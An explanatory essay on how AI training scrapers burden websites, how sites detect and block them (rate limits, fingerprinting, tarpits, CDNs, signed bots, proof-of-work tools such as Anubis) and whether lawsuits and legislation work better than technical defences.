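# Technical Defences or Legal Liability Against AI Scraping Bots

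## What AI scrapers do to websites, and the case for answering them with law

A web scraper, or crawler, is a program that downloads web pages automatically. Search engines, the Internet Archive and much academic research depend on scrapers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use them to collect the enormous amounts of text needed for training. Since late 2024, website operators have complained of bot traffic heavy enough to slow their sites or knock them offline.

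Website owners who object to scraping can use software to detect, slow, charge or block the bots. They can also use lawsuits, legislation and public pressure against the bot operators, meaning the people and companies that run scrapers or pay for the results. Many administrators describe the software route as an arms race in which each side keeps adapting to the other and neither wins for good. Some of them have concluded that the law is their better hope.

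### What a website can tell about its visitors

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the site's server a short text message that names the page and includes a few lines describing the sender. The message arrives from an IP address, a number the server uses to send the page back. Nothing in the exchange records that a human clicked a link, and a programmer can make a scraper send exactly the same lines.

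One of those lines is the user agent, the name a browser or bot gives for itself. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025) explains that software need not supply an accurate one and nobody verifies it. In a comment under Corbet's *Fighting the AI scraperbot scourge* (2025), an article on the Linux news site LWN, a reader described a scraper author who copied the user agents of popular browsers, so that any site blocking them would also block everyone using Safari, Chrome, Firefox or Edge.

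A site can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists bots by user agent and says which pages each may fetch. *You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) explains that the code-hosting service SourceHut uses its file to allow search indexers and archives and to refuse any bot that collects data for machine learning models. The file can't block a scraper, which follows it only if its programmer wrote code to read and obey it. For this reason, a US judge compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, in a ruling that *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping* (Authors Alliance, 2026) endorses.

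The IP address is harder to fake, because the site's reply has to reach it. It also belongs to a known network, so a site can distinguish a data centre from a home broadband line, and a "Windows user" browsing from a Google data centre was once easy to detect. Residential proxies removed much of that advantage. A residential proxy service passes the scraper's request to a device in somebody's house, often a phone or a television with the proxy code inside one of its apps. That device fetches the page, so the request appears to come from an ordinary household. Riley Kilmer, whose company Spur tracks these networks, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2025) that it had counted 250 million distinct residential proxy addresses in 90 days. Some of the households agreed to this, but iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* notes that users often do not know what consenting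 to "bandwidth sharing" involves.

### Server load and lost visitors

Scraping does two kinds of damage, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

The more visible effect is server load. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Creepy crawlies*, reports that git.kernel.org, which publishes the source code of the Linux kernel, runs on 90 processor cores in five locations. Of these, 14 to 16 do nothing except turn individual code changes into web pages for scrapers, which is more computing than the site uses for all its legitimate users. Scrapers could download the whole history with a single command, but instead they go through about 922 near-identical copies of the same 1.48 million changes, one page at a time.

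Bots strain servers partly because they request obscure pages as well as popular ones. Human readers mostly visit popular pages, which a site can store ready-made in a cache, but the server has to assemble each obscure page afresh. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia, said this was why bots accounted for 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic. Weinberg surveyed libraries, museums and archives in 2025, and 39 of 43 reported a recent rise in traffic. Of those, 27 blamed AI training bots and another seven thought bots might be contributing. Weinberg acknowledges that affected institutions were more likely to respond, so the proportions are a poor guide to the sector as a whole.

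Scrapers also do damage by copying a publisher's work, because a chatbot that answers from that work may leave readers no reason to visit the site. Publishers that earn money from advertising or subscriptions need those visits. In PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026), the owner of a 1.5-million-page database of charitable donors reported that Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 35,000 pages for each visitor they sent back, compared with the roughly 3,000 that the network company Cloudflare gives as the general figure. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent a visitor.

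Server load and lost readers are separate problems. A slow, polite crawler can copy an entire site without straining it, and a bigger server fixes the load without bringing back readers. Legislators can miss this distinction as easily as engineers. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, point out that under a New York bill against "stealth" crawlers, a company could legally request pages 10,000 times a minute if it gave its name.

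### Who runs the scrapers

Some AI labs run declared crawlers, which identify themselves with a recognisable user agent. A site owner can block these by name with a single rule, as PatronView's owner did with Amazon's crawler. The block works as long as the lab keeps identifying itself.

It is hard to identify who runs undeclared scrapers. Qurium's *Opaque Scrapers Hiding in the Crowd* traced one campaign to addresses in almost every country, prominently Vietnam, Brazil and India, and each address made very few requests. Observers usually assume that AI companies or their suppliers are behind such traffic. Wikimedia's *Dr Strangebot* (2026), the outline of a talk on residential proxies, attributes most of it to the AI "gold rush". The assumption is plausible but often unproven. Corbet felt certain that many unnamed companies were scraping for their own models but admitted to having no specific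 examples. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Faces Active 'Ongoing and Increasing' DDoS Attacks*, identified language-model crawlers as a significant source of the attacks on its servers and said it never expected to learn who was responsible for the rest.

A third group consists of identifiable companies that scrape websites to sell the results. One of them, Zyte, promotes a web-scraping conference in Dublin on its blog. *The anti-ban arms race* (Philar, 2026), a post on the same blog, compares anti-bot systems to the barbed wire that closed the Texas range. Google sued another of these companies, SerpApi, in December 2025. Reddit sued several scraping services and the AI search company Perplexity in October 2025.

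Finally, agents are programs that fetch a page because a user has just asked about it. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that looking at one page for one person has little in common with copying a site into a training set, and accuses Cloudflare of conflating the two in its complaint against Perplexity. That seems right about server load, but the difference is smaller for lost visitors, since the person who asked the agent may never see the page.

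### How LWN tried to defend itself

LWN shows how these distinctions affect a small site. Subscribers pay for it, but anyone can read its archive, which holds more than 750,000 articles, comments and other items dating back to 2002, as well as hundreds of thousands of archived emails. By February 2025 scrapers were slowing the site down for readers, and Corbet, its editor, considered the usual advice.

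Listing the scrapers in robots.txt achieved little because most of them never read the file. LWN had long capped how many pages one address could request in a given time, but scraper operators responded by spreading their requests over many addresses so that none reached the cap. Counting requests by blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses slowed some scrapers down. But much of the traffic came from millions of addresses worldwide, none making more than two or three requests in a week. Corbet could watch a scraper request pages in order from a sorted list, using a different address for each one.

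Other suggestions involved traps. A tarpit such as Nepenthes leads bots into an endless maze of junk pages. LWN did not try one because it might catch well-behaved search crawlers, it uses server time, and the scrapers seemed to take junk as readily as anything else. Some code was written for a honeypot, a link that only a bot would follow, but Corbet gave up on it because identifying one machine among thousands, each of which visits two or three times, changes very little.

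LWN could have bought protection from a content delivery network, a company that filters traffic between a site and its visitors, or made each browser pass a JavaScript test. Corbet disliked putting a middleman between the site and its readers, and many of those readers switch JavaScript off and value a site that works without it. One reader proposed moving older articles behind the paywall, but Corbet replied that this would defeat one of LWN's main purposes, serving as a long-term archive. The Linux kernel's source code alone contained 251 links to LWN pages.

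That left throttling and some work on the slowest parts of the server. This succeeded by LWN's own standard, because the delays went away even though the scraping continued. The defences have since held up under much worse. In 2026 Corbet reported an attack from 1.3 million addresses within a couple of hours, the most intense to that point, and said the server was coping reasonably well. During another attack, from more than 800,000 addresses, the site was turning away some real readers, and Corbet had to ask them to get in touch. He has also declined to describe the current defences in public until he knows what will replace them when they stop working. LWN's *An update on the scraper situation*, published more than a year after the original article, reported that the problem was still growing.

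### The argument for law

The case for turning to law has four premises:

1. A request carries no proof of who sent it.
2. Defenders pay again in every round, because operators adapt to whatever the last defence was.
3. Operators are often richer than the sites they scrape.
4. Some operators are identifiable companies with assets, which a court can reach.

It follows from these points that effort spent on holding operators accountable for scraping should achieve more over time than effort spent on filtering their requests. Of those who have argued parts of this case, the developer Jens Oliver Meiert comes closest to the conclusion. In *Why I Don’t Block AI Scrapers*, Meiert (2024) describes how he tried blocking, gave it up as an arms race and decided to wait for the courts, though he predicted that they would be slow and that small authors might never be compensated. News publishers have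 pushed harder for accountability. In September 2026, more than 300 media representatives went to Congress to press for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would make undisclosed bots unlawful in some circumstances.

The evidence for the second premise is good. kernel.org first blocked scrapers by user agent. When the scrapers began to pose as browsers, it blocked IP addresses and then entire networks, until the scrapers moved to residential connections. Its administrators then installed a proof-of-work tool, which makes a visitor's machine complete a small computation before receiving the page. Each setting of the tool kept the scrapers away for a few months. Ryabitsev now counts about six million requests a day for individual code changes, a third of which get past the computation. On generous assumptions, he estimates that 2% of the site's traffic is legitimate. The administrators are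 switching off features to leave less to scrape. The pattern is older than the AI boom. Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues studied online shops and found that scrapers and defenders had been responding to each other's new techniques for more than a decade.

DeVault argues that administrators have far more modest means than the AI companies and should not have to spend them accommodating scrapers. That is true of SourceHut or LWN, but not of Google. In its complaint against SerpApi, Google says that its SearchGuard defence took tens of thousands of person-hours and millions of dollars, and that SerpApi got around it anyway, according to TollBit (2026), which makes tools for publishers. If Google cannot keep a determined scraper out, money does not decide whether a defence works, and the argument rests mostly on the premise about anonymous requests.

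The disguise that gets a scraper past a filter also prevents a lawsuit, because the victim has nobody to name. This conflicts with the premise that the law can target identifiable companies. One LWN reader asked in 2025 why governments, which have not managed to stop botnets in general, should be expected to stop scrapers. Advocates of legislation can partly answer this with disclosure rules. Under the New York bill, Bailey and Vartanian explain, a news publisher could obtain a subpoena to identify a crawler's operator without showing any harm. They regard this as a threat to journalists and researchers who need to scrape anonymously, and joined a coalition that asked the governor to veto the bill. Still, liability clearly works better against companies like SerpApi than against the unidentified scrapers in Qurium's traffic logs.

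Others reject the conclusion because they think a site needs only a good enough defence. The digital rights group EFF recommends caching pages, replacing database-driven pages with static ones, and limiting request rates selectively. One LWN reader made a site fast enough that the bots no longer mattered. LWN's own record gives this view some support, but the approach has clear limits. EFF calls its measures imperfect and warns that rate limits work poorly against scrapers with many addresses. DeVault replies that some software cannot be made that efficient, and that the advice makes victims bear the burden of other people's carelessness. Another LWN reader suggested treating the bots as a free stress test, but also mentioned that a neighbour's small shop had moved to Etsy because of them. Caching also does not bring back readers who get their answers from a chatbot.

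### When scraping pays

A simple inequality puts the two approaches on the same scale. Scraping pays while

V > C + pF

where V is the value of a page to the operator, C is the cost of getting it, p is the chance that someone catches the operator and a court or regulator imposes a penalty, and F is the size of that penalty, spread over the pages scraped. Technical measures raise C. Law raises pF, the expected penalty. That last term comes from the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment, discounted by the chance of conviction.

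Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose an operator wants ten million pages worth 0.1 cents each and pays 0.02 cents to fetch one. A new defence triples that cost to 0.06 cents, but scraping remains profitable. Suppose the operator also risks a single fine for the whole job of $53,000, the maximum that Bailey and Vartanian report for the federal bill. The fine comes to 0.53 cents a page, so scraping would lose money if punishment were certain. A 1% chance of punishment adds only about 0.005 cents to the expected cost, and the operator continues. The operator stops when the chance passes roughly 7.5%. Without the new defence, the chance would have to pass 15%, so technical defences and legal penalties each reduce how strong the other must be.

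V, C, p and F vary a great deal between operators. Kernel code is valuable because its older history predates AI-generated text, and scrapers that solve the proof-of-work computation at kernel.org evidently still find V larger than C. C includes only the costs that the operator bears. In a discussion started by brennen, a web developer, Corbet doubted that proof of work would hold, because people who run scrapers on other people's machines have little reason to care how hard those machines work. p is close to zero for an anonymous operator, and F is close to zero for a company with nothing to seize.

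Defenders could "outlast" the scrapers in three senses. They could exclude bots for good, keeping C above V whatever the operators try, which kernel.org attempted and failed to do. They could keep the burden tolerable, so that scraping is still worthwhile for operators but readers do not notice it. LWN has managed this so far, but it takes constant attention. Or they could gain time, which one participant in the discussion about proof of work defended as a way to help administrators while others look for a solution at a "higher level". Action against operators and their suppliers should be judged by the same three standards. When Google disrupted IPIDEA, a very large residential proxy network, in early 2026, Corbet found that attacks on LWN eased considerably for a few months and then returned.

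## How websites detect bots and how scrapers adapt

Most popular websites do little to stop bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten test bots to 21,491 sites, and all ten got through at 65.3% of them. Meanwhile, visits by AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60% in a year, according to data from the company 51Degrees cited in Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive put automated requests of every kind at 57.5% of the total, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). These counts are probably too low, because scrapers that successfully imitate people are counted as people.

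Administrators who do defend their sites usually begin with the cheapest method and add others as scrapers get past it.

### Blocking by user agent

The simplest filter compares the user agent in each request with a list of bot names and returns an error when it finds a match. It takes very little computation and stops any bot on the list that gives its real name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) tested the names of AI crawlers on more than 3,000 reputable news sites and found that 16.9% refused requests using two names associated with Anthropic. Many more publishers ask AI crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. The share whose file disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

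Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how much a site's response depends on the name a program gives itself. In October 2026 they sent the same program to 4,705 popular sites under 15 identities, and compared each response with the one it received when it called itself Chrome. When the program used the name of an AI company's bot, 18% to 28% of the sites refused it, compared with 0.5% when it called itself Firefox. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals disappeared when the program called itself Chrome again.

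An operator that labels its bot honestly loses access that a false label would restore. Chen and colleagues note that one AI vendor has been seen switching to a generic browser name.

### Rate limits and the arithmetic of spreading

A rate limit caps how many requests each IP address can make in a given time, whatever name the bot gives. It works well against a single machine sending many requests quickly. Corbet had one in place at LWN years before the AI boom because people would try to download the whole site as quickly as possible.

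Suppose a site allows N requests per address per day, and a scraper wants M pages in a day and divides them evenly over K addresses. Each address then sends M/K requests. The limit blocks something only if M/K is larger than N, and the most that the scraper can collect in a day is K × N pages. LWN's archive of about 750,000 items gives a realistic M. With an invented limit of 100 requests a day, the results are:

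| Addresses (K) | Requests each address needs to send (M/K) | Time to copy the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750,000 | 7,500 days, or about 20 years |
| 1,000 | 750 | 7.5 days |
| 7,500 | 100 | 1 day |
| 750,000 | 1 | 1 day, with 99% of the allowance unused |

The limit has no effect on a scraper with 7,500 or more addresses. The site can lower N, but not below what a keen reader needs. In the 2025 traffic that Corbet described, no address made more than two or three requests in a week. Only a limit of one or two a week would have affected that traffic, and it would also have blocked anyone who opened a third article. An operator with the 1.3 million addresses that attacked LWN in 2026 could copy the whole archive without using any address twice.

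Limiting requests per network block helps when a scraper's addresses are concentrated in a few blocks. Suppose a scraper wants 750,000 pages and has 7,680 addresses that fill 30 blocks of 256. If the site allows each block 1,000 requests a day, the scraper can collect 30,000 pages a day and needs 25 days. If each address is in a different block, each block sends only about 98 requests in total, so the cap has no effect.

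*Logrip*, a tool described in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025), extends the idea to blocks of 65,536 addresses and looks for mechanical patterns of access within them. Its developers tested it at the Community Science Institute, which gives its data away but had to block AI crawlers because they slowed its server for human visitors. The tool is meant for crawlers in data centres, where addresses come in neighbouring groups. It helps little against residential proxies, because a block large enough to catch several of their addresses also contains many real readers.

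### Fingerprints

Some signals stay the same when a scraper changes its IP address. To open a secure connection, a browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. This list depends on the software and serves as a connection fingerprint, so a server can catch a scraping tool that identifies itself as Chrome but sends a different list from Chrome's. Sites can also build a browser fingerprint by running JavaScript that reads details such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, then checking whether they fit together. Automation software tends to leave traces too, including a setting that shows the browser is under a program's control.

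Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how much each layer reveals. They sent 12 tools, from simple download programs to AI agents that operate a browser, to their own test sites and visited the sites by hand for comparison. They then trained a classifier to tell the browser-based tools from one another and from people. It was right 60% of the time using only IP information, 45% using only the connection fingerprint, 93% using only the browser fingerprint, and 99.3% using all three. Some of the tools offer "stealth" modes to hide automation, but these often made the bot easier to detect. One of them, for example, reported a non-standard value for a permission setting.

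These figures overstate how well the classifier would work on a real site. It had already seen examples of every tool it had to recognise, and all the human visits came from two Linux machines. Real sites also receive visits from uncatalogued tools and from people using many kinds of device. Most of the accuracy comes from the browser fingerprint, which depends on JavaScript, and LWN does not want to require JavaScript.

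In practice, sites use far fewer than all the available signals. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four automated browser set-ups. Three were blocked on about 7% of sites. The fourth, Chromium running without a visible window, was blocked on 15%, and changing only its request headers would have avoided three quarters of the blocks that it alone encountered. Yet 46% of the sites checked for properties that only automated browsers have, so many sites evidently collect this information without acting on it.

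The study by Chen and colleagues supports this. One of their test clients copied Chrome's name and connection fingerprint but could not run JavaScript. Only about a tenth of the sites that accepted a full browser refused this client, though its slow requests and university network would have helped it get through.

Scrapers have adapted to fingerprinting by using real browsers and, most recently, AI agents that work inside a person's own browser and from that person's IP address. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded which tools could complete a simple form on nine sites with different defences. Two of the sites combined several measures, one using free software (including a CAPTCHA and a proof-of-work check) and the other using Cloudflare's tools. Both combinations stopped all six older scraping and automation programs. Of the 22 tool and model configurations tested, four passed the free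 combination and ten passed Cloudflare's. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, two agents that run on the user's own computer, completed the form on all nine sites when they used the model Sonnet 4.5.

Each of these tools could be identified from its fingerprints, so better use of the available signals would have blocked more of them. Even when a tool gets through, defenders benefit because running a full browser and a language model for each page costs far more than a plain download, which raises C, the operator's cost per page. Fayolle and colleagues think this currently limits large-scale use to well-funded operators and expect the gap to shrink as agents get cheaper.

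### Behaviour, decoys and tarpits

Behavioural signals come from what a visitor does over several requests. A browser that opens an article normally also fetches the images and the site's icon, while many scrapers fetch only the text. People also follow links from page to page and don't read a thousand pages in ten minutes.

A commenter named wtarreau, who helps users of the traffic-management program HAProxy deal with scraping, listed several such clues under Corbet's article and advised slowing suspicious visitors down instead of blocking them. A delay of a few seconds does little harm to a person mistaken for a bot, and it looks just like a busy server to the scraper's operator. Another reader replied that they had switched site icons off to save bandwidth, and wtarreau called this a perfect example of why such clues can only adjust the estimated probability that a visitor is a bot. The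 commenter also warned administrators to keep their methods private, because Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, had to change its defences after describing them in public.

Behaviour is hard to judge when each address appears only once or twice. Some patterns are still visible across addresses, such as the alphabetical or numerical sequence that Corbet saw in his logs. One reader suggested detecting the sequence and returning errors for the next pages in it. That might work for a while, but an operator could request pages in random order.

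Decoy links, or honeypots, can expose a bot, but that achieves little if the bot never uses the same address again, and Corbet gave up on them. In a discussion among LWN readers, malmedal proposed filling the decoy pages with more decoy links. The bot would report these to the system that hands out work, other bots would come for them, and much of the scraping would shift to a cheap "sacrificial" server. Another reader, mb, replied that the second server also costs money, and that operators who want the real pages will go back for them. Malmedal called the idea a mitigation and not a cure, which seems fair, though nobody in the discussion had measured its effect.

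Tarpits such as Nepenthes, which can waste a bot's time, take this idea furthest. A related tool called Iocaine serves garbage to try to spoil the training data of any company that collects it. According to an undated overview from United Nations University, OpenAI's crawler has reportedly escaped Nepenthes. Cloudflare's version, AI Labyrinth, sends bots to AI-generated decoy pages, but only after Cloudflare's other systems have identified them. A site that wants to keep readers and search engines out of its tarpit needs a separate way to recognise bots first.

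### Filtering by a content delivery network

A content delivery network (CDN) can combine all these signals and also compare traffic across the sites it serves, which no single site can do. Suppose a scraper avoids rate limits by spreading its requests over many addresses, with each address sending two requests to each of 1,000 sites. Each site receives only two requests per address, but a CDN in front of all 1,000 sites counts 2,000 from each address and can detect the scraper.

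CDNs already do most of the blocking that researchers can measure. In Chen and colleagues' sample, Cloudflare and Akamai stood in front of 49% of the sites and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai refused an invented research bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT's page fetcher 45% of the time, which suggests filters aimed at bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the invented bot only 0.9% of the time and ChatGPT's fetcher 27% of the time, which suggests rules that target AI companies by name.

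Among less popular sites that use Cloudflare, a quarter blocked OpenAI's training crawler but only 9% blocked its page fetcher. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a default rule against training crawlers. If they are right, a single decision at Cloudflare protects many small sites whose owners may never have changed the setting.

A filter that relies on an IP address's reputation is less effective when a scraper uses a reputable address. Fayolle and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free bot filter let through all three of the simple download programs they tested, even though the programs identified themselves by name. This was probably because the researchers connected from a university, and the filter seemed to block only addresses in known data centres. Residential proxies exploit the same weakness by mixing a scraper's requests with a household's normal browsing, so a CDN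 that blocks the address also blocks the household.

### The canary-token study

Blocking a chatbot's own scraper does not necessarily keep a page out of the chatbot's answers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced how pages reach chatbots. The researchers built 20 websites about fictitious people and companies, each with ten details that changed from visitor to visitor. One scraper might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. The sites treated each combination of user agent and network as a separate visitor and recorded the details it received. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", that pointed to the scraper that had received that version as its direct or indirect source. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers counted a match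 only when at least two details pointed to the same scraper.

The researchers could trace sources for 18 of the chatbots. Six returned details that the sites had given to visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and Moonshot's Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names. Ten returned details collected by the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or Brave, often with no public sign that the chatbot's developer used that search engine. A site owner who blocks every known AI crawler may therefore still supply chatbots through search engines, and blocking the search crawlers too could remove the site from search results.

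The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file disallowing all bots to the other ten. They queried the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content under both conditions. According to the researchers, only DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning content under both.

All 20 sites had been open for two months before the restrictions began, so the chatbots could draw on copies made earlier. Robots.txt also does not block access, so the result does not prove that scrapers had broken through. The study did not test sites that actively filtered bots or sites that were closed from the start. It does show that defences come too late for pages that scrapers or search engines have already stored, and nearly every established website has such pages.

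### Signed bots

A different approach is to let honest bots prove their identity, so that a site can admit the ones it knows. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing a draft standard for this called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

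The bot's operator creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The bot signs each request with the secret key and includes the published key's address and an expiry time. The website's server fetches the published key, uses it to check the signature and stores it for later visits. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so another scraper cannot copy the bot's identity as it can copy a user agent. Someone who intercepts a signed request could resend it until it expires, and the draft recommends limiting that period to 24 hours.

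Many sites already treat verified bots much better than unverified ones. Chen and colleagues chose 180 pages that had blocked their own program when it used the name of Anthropic's page fetcher. When they requested the same pages through the real fetcher, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, it received 77% of them. The fetcher itself declined to open another 14%, and the sites blocked only 2%. This kind of verification requires a bot operator to have its own range of addresses, which is expensive. A signature would give a small developer or a university researcher the same chance to be recognised.

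A signature only lets a site recognise a bot. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the bot, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission. An operator with a bad reputation can drop one web address and start again with another. Most importantly, a scraper that wants to hide will not sign its requests. Ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either, so the site still has to tell people from bots among its unsigned visitors. It could block all unsigned requests only if it also asked human visitors for some proof.

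Signatures may be more useful for the legal approach, because a key published on a company's own domain shows a website's owner whom to complain to or sue if the bot misbehaves. But this works only for operators that choose to identify themselves.

### Do defenders always lose?

The claim is strongest for a small site working alone. Its administrator sees only that site's traffic and has to respond to each new trick personally, while a scraper's operator can use the same trick on thousands of other sites.

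A large network such as Cloudflare can spread the cost of a new detection rule over millions of customers. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. Techdirt's *Tackling The AI Bots That Threaten To Overwhelm The Open Web* quotes a respondent to Weinberg's survey of cultural institutions who could still see bot spikes on the Cloudflare dashboard but said that none had harmed the site since the protections were added. The University of North Carolina's library got similar help from the university's central IT department, which installed an AI-based firewall that blocked the bots and let legitimate searches through.

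Scale also helps scrapers. Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, two of the tools that Fayolle and colleagues tested, advertise their ability to get past bot detection, so their developers solve the problem once for many users. BrowserUse's cloud service reached the test sites through 35 networks, and a reputation service flagged only 2% of its visits as coming from suspect addresses. Proxy companies likewise rent the same household connections to one customer after another. Even Google, with far more traffic data than most CDNs, says that SerpApi got around its defences.

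On this evidence, large defenders can keep scraping at a tolerable level and can shut out almost all bots that are cheap to run or that identify themselves. Nobody has shown that they can exclude an operator who is willing to pay for real browsers and residential addresses. A single site can get most of a large defender's advantage by becoming its customer, but it has to remain a customer to keep it. Some of the institutions in Weinberg's survey worried about depending on Cloudflare, and paying for it, indefinitely. Corbet objects that if everyone made this choice, any site of some complexity would have to hide behind one of a few large CDN companies, each of which he suspects has its own AI projects.

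## Proof of work: making each visit cost computation

Proof of work, which kernel.org adopted after its blocklists failed, requires visitors' computers to do some computation to get pages. The amount should be negligible for someone who reads ten articles but add up for someone who copies a million. The site doesn't have to identify bots, because it requires the computation from every visitor.

### How the puzzle works

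The puzzle uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character gives a completely different one. The only known way to find a text whose number starts with particular digits is to keep trying texts. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 binary digits, or bits.

1. The server sends the visitor a random string.
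2. The visitor's machine adds a number to the end of the string, computes the hash, and checks whether it begins with a required count of zero bits, b. If it doesn't, the machine tries the next number.
3. When a number works, the machine sends it back.
4. The server computes one hash to confirm the answer.

Each try has a 1 in 2^b chance of success, so a visitor needs 2^b tries on average. About one visitor in twenty needs more than three times that many. Each extra zero bit doubles the visitor's work, while the server's check still takes one hash.

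Anubis, the best-known tool of this kind for websites, counts zeros in hexadecimal digits of four bits each, so raising its difficulty by one multiplies the work by 16. Its default difficulty of 4 means 16 zero bits, or 65,536 tries. Zakaria, in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (2026), estimates that JavaScript in a browser manages about half a million tries a second, or about 0.13 seconds per search. Ormandy, in *Anubis* (2025), measured about two million tries a second on one core of a small cloud server, which therefore needs 0.03 seconds. If an hour of that core costs 2 cents, one cent buys about 58,000 solutions.

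### Hashcash and the price of spam

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a defence against spam. Adam Back independently invented a similar scheme called Hashcash. A sender had to solve a puzzle whose text included the recipient's address and the time, so nobody could reuse a solution for another recipient or save it for later. Hashcash never spread widely. Ormandy recalls an early rival, a company called Habeas, that relied on copyright. It licensed haiku for use in email headers and sued spammers who copied them.

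In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton worked out how hard a puzzle would have to be to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email if every email had to carry a solution. From industry estimates, they calculated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they thought would need an exemption.

The first case was spammers who buy their own machines. A machine cost about $1 a day to own, power and connect, and a spammer who ran 100 of them and wanted $100 a day in pay needed another $1 from each. At 0.1 cents per email, a machine had to send 2,000 emails a day to earn that $2. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzle would have to keep each machine below that number, which means taking 43.2 seconds of the day's 86,400 for each email.

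The result depends heavily on the price per email. The going rate in 2004 was nearer 0.005 cents, and at that price a 2.2-second puzzle would have been enough. Laurie and Clayton used 0.1 cents because spammers had charged that much in the past and advertisers could afford to pay it again. At the response rate they found, about one sale per 33,000 emails, advertising at 0.1 cents would cost $33 per sale, less than the $50 a mortgage lead was worth.

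They thought spammers were more likely to use other people's computers. Viruses had recently infected about a million machines, and spammers who controlled that many would pay nothing for the computation. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that took nearly six minutes to solve, which would limit each hijacked machine to 250 emails a day.

Laurie and Clayton looked at the sending records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider to see whom these limits would hurt.

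| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Emails allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with average legitimate use | 8 times, after allowing for spammers' faster machines | 4 times |
| Legitimate customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Legitimate customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

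The hourly figures are worse because spammers' machines run all day, while many people switch on a computer and send everything at once. The busiest legitimate senders sent more email than a spammer could be allowed to send, so any puzzle hard enough to make spam unprofitable would also have stopped them. Laurie and Clayton thought proof of work needed a gap of many orders of magnitude between spammers and legitimate senders, but they had found a factor of 4 or 8.

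The table gives the figures from their revised version of September 2004. In the original, from May, they set the first limit at 1,750 emails a day and found that it would affect only 0.13% of customers, because they hadn't yet reduced the limit to allow for spammers' faster machines. They also wrote that a product needed a profit margin of at least $4.35 to be worth advertising at 0.1 cents an email, but their own response rate gives about $43. This is probably the "arithmetic howler" for which they thank a reader in the revised version. Correcting it weakens their argument a little, because fewer products clear the higher margin, but mortgage leads and fake medicines still do. They originally concluded that proof of work would not solve spam, but in the revision they rejected only a simple scheme in which every email carries a puzzle. They allowed that mixed schemes might spare known senders,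 though they expected such schemes to be complex and fragile.

Green, Juen and colleagues, in *Reconstructing Hash Reversal based Proof of Work Schemes* (2011), replied that Laurie and Clayton's 2004 paper contained a miscalculation and ignored puzzles whose difficulty adapts. The second point is more serious, since Laurie and Clayton's dilemma comes from giving everyone equally hard puzzles. Green and colleagues simulated a few attackers competing with ordinary users for access to a server. An attacker with a graphics card could solve puzzles more than 600 times faster than a good desktop processor. This speed defeated puzzles of fixed difficulty and puzzles that got harder for everyone when the server was busy. Puzzles that got harder only for clients making too many requests still worked.

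That solution requires the server to recognise a returning client, and Green and colleagues thought the IP address was usually enough for this. This was a reasonable assumption in 2011, but when a scraper uses each address only once or twice, every request appears to come from a new, well-behaved client.

### Anubis

Xe Iaso, a software developer, wrote Anubis in what Iaso calls "an afternoon of rage" because Amazon's scraper was overwhelming a personal code server. By the time Iaso told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) this story, UNESCO was using Anubis. Kernel.org has also installed it.

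Anubis stands in front of a website and checks the user agent of each request. If it resembles a browser's, Anubis returns a page of JavaScript containing the puzzle. The browser solves it and receives a cookie that admits it without further puzzles for seven days. By default, according to the Anubis documentation, the cookie works only from the IP address it was issued to.

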